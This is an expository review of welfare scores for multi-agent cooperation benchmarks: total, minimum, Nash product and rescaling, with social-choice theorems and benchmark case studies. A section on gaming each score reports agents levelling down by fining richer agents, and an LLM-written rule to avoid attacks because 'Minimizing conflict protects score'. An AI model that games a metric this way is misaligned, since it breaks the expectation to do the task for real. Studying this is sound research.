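The remaining two games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Suppose each player gets $R$ if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, the other gets $T$, which is more than $R$, and the cooperator gets $S$, which is less. The minimum always favours mutual cooperation, because $R$ is greater than $S$. The total favours it if $2R > T + S$, and in that case the Nash product must favour it too:

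$$(T-d)(S-d) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{T+S}{2}-d\Big)^2 \;<\; (R-d)^2$$

Here $d$, the reference point, is each player's lowest payoff in the game. The first step holds because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The second step follows from the condition on the total.

All 490 Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios meet this condition by a wide margin. In Chicken, 61 per cent meet it, 33 per cent are exact ties, and in the remaining 6 per cent the total is higher if only one player gives way. The ties and exceptions make up about a tenth of the benchmark and account for the disagreement.

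The models' ranking hardly changes either. If the six games count equally, all three rules rank the 15 models in the same order, from Claude 4.5 Opus at the top to Qwen3 30B at the bottom. If every scenario counts equally, which gives Chicken more weight, switching from the total to the minimum reorders only models within about three percentage points of each other.

Individual scores change within Chicken. Claude 4.5 Opus rises from 92 per cent under the total to 97 per cent under the minimum, while Grok 4.1 Fast falls from 54 to 40. The minimum gives no credit for outcomes that tie on the total but in which only one side gives way.

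Some of this agreement comes from counting only how often a model reaches the best outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro's choices led to mutual cooperation in 9 per cent of scenarios and mutual defection in 76 per cent. In the other 15 per cent or so, one side exploited the other. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures are 8, 65 and 27 per cent.

Suppose every scenario had the payoffs from the earlier example: 3 each if both agents cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if one exploits the other. DeepSeek would have the higher average total, 3.1 against 2.8, but Gemini would have the higher average minimum, 1.0 against 0.9. If the benchmark averaged welfare instead of counting best outcomes, which of the two ranked higher would depend on whether it used the total or the minimum.

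The designers chose symmetric games to study strategy separately from differences in power or information. That is reasonable for their purpose, but such games leave out lasting, unequal roles like those that caused the disagreement in Clean Up. The high agreement is therefore a poor guide to larger groups in which one agent can end up doing everyone else's work.

### A negotiation with six parties

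A 2024 benchmark by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues comes closer to that situation. Six parties played by language models negotiate five issues in a construction project, such as the height of a tower, over 24 rounds. Each party can get up to 100 points from a deal and has a private minimum. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the two that have a veto, so it can leave one party below its minimum.

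Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with more models. They reported the minimum and the Nash product alongside the total, to check that the models weren't raising the total by ganging up on one party. They plotted all three scores during the negotiation for a weak model and a strong one, and found that the minimum and the product largely followed the total. The total fell by about 5.8 points per round for the weak model, Phi-3.5-mini, and rose by about 0.9 for the strong one.

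This doesn't show whether the choice of score changes how models rank. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues don't rank the models by the minimum or the product, and the two models they plotted were so far apart that any sensible score would probably separate them. Scores that rise and fall together within one negotiation can still rank two similar models differently.

Their success rates offer a rough substitute, because a deal that satisfies all six parties leaves nobody short. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached deals acceptable to at least five parties in 95 and 90 per cent of games. For deals acceptable to all six, the order reverses, at 55 and 65 per cent. Qwen2.5-72B did better than GPT-4o on the five-party measure, by 85 to 75 per cent, but worse on the six-party measure, by 0 to 10 per cent. Each model played only 20 games, so these gaps are only one or two games, too small to show that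 the ranking really changes.

The choice of game had a much larger effect. In the basic game, when a deal needed only five parties, Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and GPT-4o mini in 55 per cent. In another of the benchmark's games, Mistral-Small never succeeded, while GPT-4o mini again succeeded in 55 per cent of runs.

### Training for different scores

A score can also shape agents' behaviour, because developers may train agents to do well on it. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues show how such training can go wrong when developers choose different scores. In their main example, two players each pick a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If both pick Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both pick Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they pick differently, neither gets anything.

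When the pair plays repeatedly, the total is highest if they always pick Bach, and the minimum is highest if they always pick Stravinsky. With payoffs measured from zero, the Nash product is highest if they alternate, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Each plan is a reasonable way to cooperate, but an agent following one won't do well with a partner following another. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem, since all of these rules favour constant cooperation.

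Stastny and colleagues trained agents to cooperate according to a given score and to punish a partner that departed from the plan. One version maximised the total payoff, and the other maximised a score that penalises unequal outcomes. The table gives average payoffs per round over 40 training runs. Self-play pairs two players from the same run, and cross-play pairs players from different runs.

| Players | First player | Second player |
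|---|---|---|
| Both trained for the total, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both trained for the total, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both trained for equality, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both trained for equality, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One trained for each, cross-play | **0.00** | **0.00** |

Both kinds of agent do well with partners trained for the same score. When the two kinds are paired with each other, they get nothing, regardless of which player was trained for which score. One keeps choosing Bach and the other Stravinsky, and each treats the other as a defector. Self-play doesn't reveal this failure, and changing the welfare aggregate wouldn't help, because pairs trained for the same score look successful under all of them. A benchmark has to test the agents in cross-play to find it.

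Agents can end up with incompatible plans even if nobody chose different scores for them. Stastny and colleagues also tested LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its actions will affect its partner's learning. Separate runs settled on different plans by chance. Average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play to 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play.

Developers could avoid the mismatch by agreeing on one score beforehand, which is a reason to share a welfare aggregate even if none is ideal. Stastny and colleagues discuss another option, in which agents announce which scores they are willing to follow and pick one at random from those they have in common. An agent that accepts several scores is then less likely to deadlock, but a partner can exploit this flexibility by accepting only its own preferred score.

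Cross-play can fail for reasons other than different ideas of fairness. In *GT-HarmBench*, pairs of different models reached the highest total about 6 percentage points less often than pairs of copies. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate fell from 88 to 67 per cent, mostly because it cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners that defected. In Battle of the Sexes, mixed pairs did about 6 points better, because two copies of a model often each chose their own preferred option.

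### When to expect disagreement

A group's Nash welfare divided by its average return per agent measures how evenly its returns are shared, and equals 1 when every agent gets the same. Between two groups of equal size, the one with the higher total return therefore ranks lower on Nash welfare if it trails in evenness by a larger factor than it leads in total return.

In five-agent Clean Up, the most productive group harvested 13 per cent more than the group with the highest Nash welfare, but its evenness was about 0.23, while the other group's was nearly 1. Among groups of three, excluding the one in which an agent harvested nothing, harvest size determined the ranking because the largest harvest was more than twice the smallest, while evenness varied only from 0.84 to nearly 1.

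Large differences in evenness are likely when a game includes work that earns no reward, the same agent can keep doing it, and the others can't compensate that agent. Unequal payoffs can have the same effect if the highest total favours one player, as in the concert game. The agents also have to be skilled enough to produce something worth dividing. A designer whose environment has these features can run a small pilot with several kinds of agent and compare their totals and evenness before choosing a score. The pilot should include agents trained to maximise the group's total, because a test with only selfish agents could miss the split between eaters and cleaners.

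## Can returns be compared across agents?

Any score that combines several agents' returns assumes that the agents can be compared in some way. Adding returns assumes that a point is worth the same to every agent. Taking the minimum assumes that an agent with 15 points is worse off than one with 16, even if their reward functions differ. Economists have worked out which scoring rules remain possible under each such assumption.

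### Four assumptions

They ask which changes to the numbers would leave their meaning intact. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the temperature readings but not which of two days was warmer. Likewise, a ranking of groups shouldn't change if we rewrite the returns in a way that keeps every meaningful comparison between agents. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out four versions of this requirement for engineers who automate the sharing of resources such as road space and grid capacity. The paper uses costs, which the table converts to returns. The multipliers $a$ and $a_i$ are positive.

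| What is comparable across agents | Changes that must not affect the ranking | A statement that makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| The order of levels | The same increasing function for every agent | "A is worse off than B" |
| Units | $x_i \to a x_i + b_i$ | "A gained more than B lost" |
| Levels and units | $x_i \to a x_i + b$ | Both of the above |
| Neither | $x_i \to a_i x_i + b_i$ | "A gained twice as much in this group as in that one" |

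The next table applies some of these changes to groups S (50, 50, 50, 1), Q (30, 25, 20, 15) and R (16, 16, 16, 16) and lists the winner under four scoring rules. Bold marks a change of winner. The Nash rule measures gains from zero, except in the third row, where it measures the fourth agent's gain from its 20 free points.

| Change to the returns | Total | Minimum | Nash product | Smallest gap |
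|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | S | R | Q | R |
| Take the logarithm of every return | **Q** | R | undefined | R |
| Give the fourth agent 20 free points | S | **S** | Q | **Q** |
| Multiply the fourth agent's returns by ten | **Q** | **Q** | Q | **S** |

Giving one agent free points doesn't change which group has the highest total, because it raises every group's total equally. Taking the logarithm of all returns doesn't change which group has the highest minimum, because an increasing function never changes who is worst off. Only the winner under the Nash product stays the same when one agent's units change, as the earlier example with 10 points per apple showed. Doubling everyone's returns and adding 5 would not change the winner under any of the three measures, provided the reference point changes in the same way.

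### Order alone leads to the minimum

The theorems share a few conditions. Under the Pareto condition, an outcome that is better for everyone ranks higher. Independence requires the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on the agents' returns in those two. Anonymity means the agents' names don't matter. There must be at least three outcomes, and the rule must work for any returns.

Suppose a designer trusts only statements about who is worse off than whom. If two agents' returns change from 4 and 10 to 5 and 9, the poorer agent gains 1 and the richer loses 1. Taking logarithms of the returns makes the gain about twice the loss, while squaring them makes the loss about twice the gain. Both changes keep the order of the returns, so the rule can't use the sizes of gains and losses and must always favor the agent at the same rank.

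Hall and colleagues report that the only rules left are those that score a group by the agent at one fixed rank, such as the poorest, the median or the richest. Of these, only the minimum satisfies the mild equity condition they add, which is that a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one never makes things worse if it leaves their order unchanged and affects nobody else.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reach leximin instead, which breaks ties in the minimum by looking at the next-poorest agent. They use a stronger Pareto condition, under which an outcome ranks higher if somebody gains and nobody loses. They also require that agents who are indifferent between all the outcomes have no influence on the ranking. If two agents then disagree and one is worse off either way, the rule must always side with the worse-off agent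 or always with the better-off one. Their equity condition excludes only leximax, the mirror image of leximin that puts the richest agent first.

The two results differ because Hall and colleagues require continuity, meaning that tiny changes in the returns can't overturn a clear ranking. Leximin ranks returns of 1.001 and 4 above returns of 1 and 100, but removing the extra 0.001 reverses the order. A designer who wants continuity has to use the minimum and accept that it ties outcomes whose lowest returns are equal.

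### Comparable units lead to the sum

Suppose the designer can compare gains and losses across agents but not levels. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the sum is then the only rule that satisfies the strong Pareto condition, independence and anonymity. They adapted the theorem from the mathematician John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty.

A small example shows how the proof works. One outcome gives two agents 2 and 10, and another gives them 5 and 7, so both totals are 12. Subtracting 2 from the first agent's return in both outcomes, and 7 from the second agent's, doesn't change the ranking, because the ranking doesn't depend on constants added to each agent's returns. The outcomes become (0, 3) and (3, 0). These contain the same returns in a different order, so they tie, and the original outcomes must tie too.

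In larger groups, the designer sorts each outcome's list of returns from lowest to highest, subtracts the smaller of the two returns at each position from both lists, and repeats. Each round leaves more zeros. If the two outcomes have the same total, both lists end up as all zeros, so the outcomes tie.

An outcome with a higher total must then rank higher. For example, returns of 2 and 12 must rank above returns of 5 and 7. Adding 1 to each return in the second outcome gives 6 and 8, which is better for both agents than 5 and 7 and ties with 2 and 12 because both pairs add up to 14.

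This is weaker support for the total than it may seem. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the sum's lack of concern for distribution is built into the assumption about levels. Identifying the poorest agent requires comparing levels, which the assumption rules out. A designer who thinks an agent with 1 apple is worse off than an agent with 50 has no reason to accept that assumption.

### Comparing both leaves a choice

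d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that someone who allows comparisons between individuals at all would most naturally allow both kinds. In standard Clean Up this seems right, because every agent gets one point per apple and starts from zero. The economist Kevin Roberts worked out which rules are then possible. As Hall and colleagues give his result, converted to returns, the score must have the form

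$$\bar x + g(x_1 - \bar x, \dots, x_N - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average return and $g$ depends on how far each agent is from it. Doubling all these distances must double $g$, and the score must still rise when every agent gains.

If $g$ is zero, the score is the per-capita return. If $g$ is the lowest return minus the average return, the score is the minimum. If $g$ is minus half the average absolute gap between the returns of two agents picked at random with replacement, the score is the Gini-adjusted total divided by $N$. So in a game where returns are fully comparable, the theorem doesn't determine whether to use the total, the minimum or the Gini-adjusted total.

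Nash welfare measured from a fixed zero doesn't have this form, and neither do most other power means, because adding the same constant to every return can change which result they rank first. These measures require a meaningful zero. A count of apples has a natural zero, and every power mean keeps its ranking if the designer allows only a common change of units. But a participation bonus would move the zero without making anyone cooperate better.

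### If nothing is comparable

If each agent's returns can have their own units and zero, no anonymous rule can rank outcomes consistently and always favor an outcome that every agent prefers. Suppose two agents get returns of (3, 1) in one outcome and (1, 2) in another, so they disagree about which is better. By choosing new units and a new zero for each agent, the designer can turn these returns into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which an anonymous rule must treat as tied. The same works for any two outcomes on which the agents disagree, so (4, 1.5) also ties with (1, 2). Then (4, 1.5) must tie with (3, 1), even though both agents prefer (4, 1.5).

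Without anonymity, the only rules left are dictatorships, which always follow the same agent's preferences. This is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which starts from preferences that show only which outcome a person likes better. d'Aspremont and Gevers explain why knowing how much an agent gains or loses doesn't help. Without a common scale, an agent's gain can be compared only with another gain by the same agent. That comparison takes at least three outcomes, but independence limits the rule to two.

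A fixed reference outcome provides the third outcome. If both agents in the example would otherwise get 0, the first agent's gain is three times as large in the first outcome as in the second, and the second agent's gain is twice as large in the second as in the first. These ratios are the same in any units. The product of the two agents' gains is 3 in the first outcome and 2 in the second, so the Nash product ranks the first higher. Hall and colleagues report that the Nash product is the only anonymous rule left once the ranking may depend on one such reference outcome. They require the reference outcome to be worse for every agent than the outcomes being compared.

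Their simulation of a video server shows what giving up comparisons means in practice. The server divides its transmitting power among three viewers whose connections differ in quality. Maximising the total frame rate gives all the power to the viewers who can use it best and none to the others. Maximising the lowest frame rate gives everyone the same frame rate, however much power the worst connection needs. Maximising the Nash product gives every viewer equal power as long as nobody has reached the full frame rate, so viewers with worse connections get lower frame rates.

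### Rescaling each agent to its own range

A common way to handle incomparable returns is to rescale them so that each agent's worst possible result counts as 0 and its best as 1. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, recommend this for social dilemmas where agents face different payoffs. In their example, two prisoners play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second gets five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. The table shows their payoffs, with each year in prison counting as −1.

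| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Minimum | Gap | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | **−7** | −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the first cooperates | −3, −5 | −8 | **−5** | **2** | 0, 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 0, −8 | −8 | −8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | −9 | −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

With the original payoffs, both the minimum and the gap favour the outcome in which the second prisoner exploits the first. If the second prisoner dislikes being behind, it would have a reason to defect against a cooperator, since this narrows the gap from 5 years to 2. Demir and colleagues found that existing fairness-based training methods can reward defection in this way. After rescaling, the total and the minimum both favour mutual cooperation, while the gap is zero whenever the prisoners make the same choice. The total also favoured mutual cooperation before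 rescaling, because the five fixed years don't change how the outcomes rank by total.

Rescaling still compares the agents. Giving both prisoners 0.67 treats them as equally well off when one serves a year and the other six. That is reasonable if the goal is to judge whether each prisoner cooperated. But someone who uses the minimum because they care about the worst-off prisoner would probably want to count the extra five years. Rescaling also assumes that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to both prisoners. In this example both ranges are three years, but if one prisoner's sentence could vary by three days and the other's by three years, rescaling would count a day for the first as much as a year for the second.

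In longer games nobody knows each agent's range in advance, so Demir and colleagues keep a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards fade, and use the lowest and highest values that total has reached so far. They combined this with two other changes to the training method and found that cooperation emerged faster in asymmetric games. Such a moving range would be risky as a benchmark score, because an agent that has never had much can seem better off than one that has far more. A cleaner that has never had more than 2 and now has 2 gets a 1, while an eater that has fallen from 60 to 30 gets at most 0.5.

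### A bad group can change the winner

A benchmark could also take the ranges from the groups it is comparing. Among S, Q and R, the first three agents' returns run from 16 to 50 and the fourth's from 1 to 16. The benchmark might then add a group F, whose first three agents have fined one another down to −50 each and whose fourth has 10.

| Group | Sum of rescaled returns without F | Sum of rescaled returns with F |
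|---|---|---|
| S | **3.00** | 3.00 |
| Q | 1.73 | **3.18** |
| R | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| F | | 0.60 |

F is worse for every agent than Q or R, yet adding it moves the lead from S to Q. F widens the first three agents' ranges to 100 points, so their advantage in S counts for less, while the fourth agent's range stays the same. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow had already pointed out this sensitivity to alternatives that are worse for everyone. On a leaderboard, a new entry that is worse for every agent could change which of two older entries ranks higher.

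In economics, relative utilitarianism means rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adding the results. It gives everyone the same influence over the result, much like an election in which each voter scores every candidate from 0 to 1. It also fixes the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified. Karni and Weymark derive it by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. The added condition requires impartiality when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

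Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) derives the rule in its title from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their starting point is that Arrow's independence condition has to be dropped if comparisons between people must rest on those people's own preferences. To say that one person prefers $x$ to $y$ more strongly than another prefers $y$ to $x$, an evaluator has to see how each ranks $x$ and $y$ against other outcomes.

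*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) compares two ways to set the range. If the range covers only the options currently available, the rule keeps independence, but removing an option can change how the rest rank. If it covers everything that could conceivably happen, removing an option doesn't affect how the rest rank, but the ranking depends on people's views about outcomes that aren't available. Peitler and Schlag prove that each version is the only rule satisfying its own set of conditions.

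An example they take from an earlier paper by Pearce shows how much the result depends on which outcomes set each child's range. Under option $x$, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option $y$, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only $x$ and $y$ count, the difference of one toy is the whole range for each of the four, so $x$ wins by 4 to 1. If the range also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one toy hardly matters, and $y$ wins by almost 5 to 4.

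In a benchmark, the narrow range has the same effect on an agent with little at stake. If the group's actions can change that agent's return by at most one apple, that apple counts as much as another agent's entire harvest. The wide range avoids this, but someone has to decide which outcomes are conceivable.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) observes that many papers on voting and on dividing resources assume rescaled utilities, and justify this only with a reason or two or by citing earlier work that did the same. A common method rescales each agent's values for all the items to add up to 1. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, this is the same as setting the value of having no items to 0 and the value of having all of them to 1.

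### Agents that act for people

An AI agent's returns may be in different units from the interests of the person it represents. Sourbut and colleagues study this in delegation games, where each person hands a decision to an agent. To compare a person's preferences with their agent's, they subtract a typical value from each set of payoffs and divide the result by its size. In their experiments, the typical value is the average payoff over all outcomes, and the size is the square root of the sum of squared differences from that average. Two sets of payoffs then become identical exactly when they express the same preferences over outcomes and lotteries over them.

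However, they keep the original sizes as weights instead of adding up the rescaled payoffs, because the sizes determine how the agents will trade one person's interests against another's. In their example of two self-driving cars, both cars' payoffs run from 0 to 6, while the first passenger's run from 2 to 4 and the second's from 0 to 6. A point for the first car therefore corresponds to a third of a point for its passenger, and a point for the second car to a full point.

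Suppose the cars shared their passengers' preferences perfectly and differed from them only in these units. A change that gave the first car 3 points and took 2 from the second would raise the cars' total by 1. The first passenger would gain 1 and the second would lose 2, so the passengers' total would fall by 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that fully capable and perfectly aligned agents always reach an outcome that is Pareto-optimal for the people, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. But the agents are sure to reach the people's highest total only if the ratio between the person's units and the agent's is the same for every pair. A benchmark that adds the agents' returns could therefore give its highest score to a result that is poor for the people they represent.

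### What the payoffs stand for

In Clean Up, an apple is worth one point to every agent because the designers wrote the rules that way. These points can be compared like goals in football, which count the same for both teams regardless of which one cares more about winning. The comparison is harder to justify when the points are meant to represent something outside the game, such as the interests of a government or a fishing village.

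Many designers settle this question without discussing it. In the six-party negotiation over a construction project, each party's best deal is worth 100 points, so adding up the points treats those best deals as equally important. In the Concordia contest, a language model scored how well events had turned out for each agent, but a 7 for a striking worker may not mean the same as a 7 for a village elder. Counting how many agents acted cooperatively, as the contest's organisers proposed, avoids that comparison.

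The exact numbers can matter even when both players' payoffs follow the same pattern. In the earlier game of Chicken, the total is 6 whether both players give way and get 3 each or only one does and they get 1 and 5. If the second player's payoffs were 10 per cent larger, the total would be 6.3 if both gave way, 6.1 if only the second did and 6.5 if only the first did, which would make that the best outcome. The many ties of this kind in *GT-HarmBench* would break just as easily. The Nash product, measured from a crash worth 0 to each player, is highest when both give way with either set of numbers.

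Hall and colleagues propose judging stand-in numbers by whether they rank outcomes as the true stakes would. For the total, a point has to represent the same real benefit for every agent, though each agent can have its own zero. For the minimum, the same increasing function has to convert true stakes to points for every agent. For the Nash product, a point can be worth a different amount to each agent, as long as each agent's points are proportional to its real gains.

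The main example is a grid operator that has to limit how much solar power households feed into the network. Once a household is selling power, it loses a fixed amount for each further unit it can't sell, but the operator doesn't know what that amount is for each household. If the reference outcome is selling nothing, the operator can apply the Nash product by measuring sales alone. To add up the households' losses, it would need to know what a unit is worth to each of them.

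Payoffs written by a language model probably fail the test for the total more often than the test for the Nash product. A model that has to describe each party's outcomes on a scale from −10 to 10 may well use most of the scale for everyone, however much each party has at stake. A designer can check whether this matters by doubling and halving one party's payoffs and seeing if the ranking of the agents changes. If it does, the result depends on the relative scale of the parties' payoffs, which nobody deliberately chose.

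Sourbut and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach for artificial agents, which may have no well-being to measure and whose utilities may not be comparable. A benchmark can still count an outcome as a cooperative success if it leaves every agent better off than some uncooperative baseline. This test, like swap envy, requires no comparison between agents, but it leaves many pairs of groups unranked.

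### When an apple is worth double to some agents

In their October 2026 test, Mohamed and colleagues gave two of the five Clean Up agents double the reward per apple and also varied what the agents knew. Some saw the others' true rewards. The rest judged the others' outcomes by assuming that everyone earned the same per apple as they did. The table shows how many points the poorest agent ended with.

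| Social preference | Agents saw true rewards | Agents judged by their own valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 1 | **101** |
| Mixed | 16 | **121** |
| Inequity-averse | 117 | **224** |

Agents that couldn't see the others' rewards shared more evenly under all three preferences, and the groups' totals were similar. Seeing the difference in value didn't lead agents to act on it, since those with the higher reward ate about as many apples as the others either way. Agents that saw true rewards may have left slightly more of the cleaning to those with the lower reward, but the runs varied too much to be sure, and in some of them a single agent ate more than 700 apples.

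The test is limited because Mohamed and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen when all apples were worth the same, and those settings penalized agents only weakly for being ahead. They say that agents with true rewards and a strong penalty might respond to the difference in value.

As in the earlier example with 30 apples, only the Nash product favours this equal division. Whether the division was fair depends on what the second point represents. If an apple really does those two agents twice as much good, the other three are worse off, and scoring by the minimum rightly focuses on them. If the designer just recorded some agents' apples in different units, all five are equally well off.

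## How each score can be gamed

People who try to raise a score often find ways that don't improve what it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), which deals with clients who jointly train a shared model, distinguishes behaviour that improves welfare from behaviour that only improves the metric. In a cooperation benchmark, trained agents, the developers who tune them and the benchmark's designers can all improve the metric without improving welfare. This can happen without bad intentions, since a training algorithm keeps whatever raises its reward and a developer naturally reports the version that scored best.

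### Levelling down

Derek Parfit based a well-known objection to egalitarianism on levelling down, which makes a group more equal without helping anyone. In *Equality or priority* (1991), he argued that if inequality is bad in itself, a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than one where some people are better off. Most people find this conclusion unacceptable.

The table shows levelling down in two of the example groups. In S, the three richer agents lose 34 apples each. In Q, only the richest agent loses any, and it ends up tied for richest.

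| Returns | Total | Minimum | Nash welfare | Gini-adjusted total | AI Economist's formula | Gini coefficient (lower is better) | Largest gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: 50, 50, 50, 1 | 151 | 1 | 18.8 | 114.25 | 102 | 0.243 | 49 |
| S after levelling: 16, 16, 16, 1 | 49 | 1 | 8.0 | 37.75 | 34 | **0.230** | **15** |
| Q: 30, 25, 20, 15 | 90 | 15 | 21.8 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 0.139 | 15 |
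| Q after levelling: 25, 25, 20, 15 | 85 | 15 | 20.8 | 76.25 | 73.3 | **0.103** | **10** |

Only the Gini coefficient and the largest gap reward the losses. The total, Nash welfare and the Gini-adjusted total fall in both cases. The minimum doesn't change in either case, so a group scored by it can destroy any amount of the richer agents' harvest without lowering its score, as long as no agent falls below the poorest. The AI Economist's formula gives the richest agent no weight, so Q's loss doesn't lower that score either.

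Parfit preferred the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Nash welfare fits that view, because an extra apple raises the score more when a poorer agent gets it, and a loss never raises it. The Gini-adjusted total is closer to a moderate egalitarianism that values equality but holds that levelling down always makes the outcome worse overall. Parfit (2012) didn't think this was enough to defend the theory, because it can still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. The same worry applies to a leaderboard with a separate equality column, where S's equality score rises from 0.757 to 0.770 after the group loses 102 apples.

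Levelling down happens in practice. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) reports that developers often satisfy fairness measures by making a model perform worse for every group of people, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. Hughes and colleagues' agents also levelled down when they destroyed a richer player's apples. In Commons Harvest, agents that disliked being behind and could see the others' rewards had a similar reason to fine whoever was ahead. Mohamed and colleagues report that groups of these agents averaged a total of −1,935. Only the fining beam can push a total that low, though a few bad runs probably account for most of the loss. The fines didn't make the agents equal, since the poorest averaged −771.

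### High Nash welfare without cooperation

The October 2026 results for Commons Harvest with seven agents show a less obvious problem. The control in the table adds a share of each agent's own recent rewards to its current reward and ignores other agents' rewards.

| Agents | Total | Nash welfare | Minimum | Average step at which agents ate apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 46 |
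| Five methods with social preferences, at settings chosen for Nash welfare | 209–214 | 29.8–30.5 | 26.5–28.2 | 45–49 |
| Control that ignores the others | 302 | **42.0** | **31.2** | 108 |
| Benevolent, estimates change the credit | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 195 |
| Mixed, true rewards | **744** | 26.5 | 3.2 | **349** |

The five methods in the second row are almost indistinguishable from selfish agents on every measure. They harvested as little and stripped the orchard as early, so their social preferences seem to have had hardly any effect. The setting chosen for Nash welfare also gave the highest total for two of these methods, but not for the other three. For instance, the mixed agents that used estimates in their reward harvested 280 apples at the setting chosen for the total and 214 at the one chosen for Nash welfare.

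The poorest of those mixed agents went from 3.5 apples to 26.5, so this isn't levelling down in the strict sense. Somebody who cares only about outcomes could reasonably prefer the second setting. But it is a poor result for a benchmark meant to detect restraint, and Mohamed and colleagues call it the failure mode of the metric. The control's first place is stronger evidence of the same problem, because its agents have no social preference.

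The minimum has the same weakness and ranks selfish agents above all three of the most productive groups. The total avoids this weakness but scores a near-monopoly highly. In the group that harvested 657 apples, one agent took about 560, and the other six shared fewer than 100. The Gini-adjusted total would penalise this so heavily that the selfish agents would rank higher, with at least 197 against at most about 180 for that group.

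### Tuning on the score

A developer who tries a hundred settings and reports the best result is partly reporting luck, so Mohamed and colleagues retrained their chosen settings on new seeds. In five-agent Clean Up, the benevolent agents that used estimates to adjust credit harvested 1,551 apples in the tuning runs but 1,286 in the new ones. Their Nash welfare fell proportionally less, from 227 to 214.

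Other choices failed completely, which can happen with any aggregate because a setting can win the tuning runs by luck. In Commons Harvest, one setting for benevolent agents had the highest total return in three tuning runs and then averaged −1,604. In Clean Up with a limited view, the researchers used only two tuning runs to choose a setting for selfish agents with memory, and those agents later harvested three apples.

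Kumar and colleagues optimized directly for a welfare score by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the rules for their six agents. The model's instructions included the current rules' score, productivity and rate of conflict. The winning rules scored 0.577 during the search and averaged 0.556 over ten runs. Two of those runs came from the search, which probably makes the average slightly too high. Any such bias is small compared with the gap between that average and the 0.249 scored by the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules they used for comparison.

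More importantly, the score does not require agents to meet the game's own goal, which is to finish both building projects with a survivor on each team. A run with two survivors, no conflict and two finished projects would score 0.6. The ten runs scored between 0.55 and 0.57, so none of them finished both projects. The search more than doubled the comparison score without producing rules that met the goal.

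One of the winning rules is not to attack because "Minimizing conflict protects score", a reason that no longer applies when agents aren't being scored. The penalty also stops growing after ten attacks or thefts, so agents could commit more without lowering the score further. This loophole is hypothetical here, because agents following the winning rules never attacked anyone.

### Choosing a baseline

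Designers often report results relative to a baseline, and a weak baseline makes every result above it look better. In one of Kumar and colleagues' baselines, agents are told to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources. This baseline scored zero, and they acknowledge that it is an extreme case, not realistic self-interest. Their percentages also depend on where the scale starts. If they had left out the fixed 0.1 that both sets of rules earned for survival, the same runs would have shown an improvement of 206 per cent instead of the reported 123 per cent.

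Within one game, changing a baseline shared by all agents can change the ranking under Nash welfare, as when S overtook Q, but not under the total, the minimum or the Gini-adjusted total. When a benchmark rescales its scores and averages them over several games, the choice of baselines can change the ranking under any of these aggregates. Suppose entry X scores 10 and 6 in two games, entry Y scores 8 and 9, and the best possible score in each game is 10. With baselines of zero, Y leads 0.85 to 0.80. If the designer raises the first game's baseline to 7, X leads 0.80 to 0.62.

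A designer could also choose the aggregate after seeing the results, which would be enough to make any of groups S, Q and R win. *GT-HarmBench* mainly reports the total, but it also compares the total with the minimum and the Nash product and notes that the three aggregates largely agree. Publishing this comparison lets readers judge how much the choice matters.

### Leaving agents out

If a benchmark leaves the poorest agent in S out of the count, the remaining returns are 50, 50 and 50. The total falls by one apple, but the per-capita return rises from 37.75 to 50, Nash welfare from 18.8 to 50, the minimum from 1 to 50 and the Gini-adjusted total from 114.25 to 150. The largest gap falls to zero. Leaving out an agent also raises the total if its return is negative, which can happen when other agents fine it.

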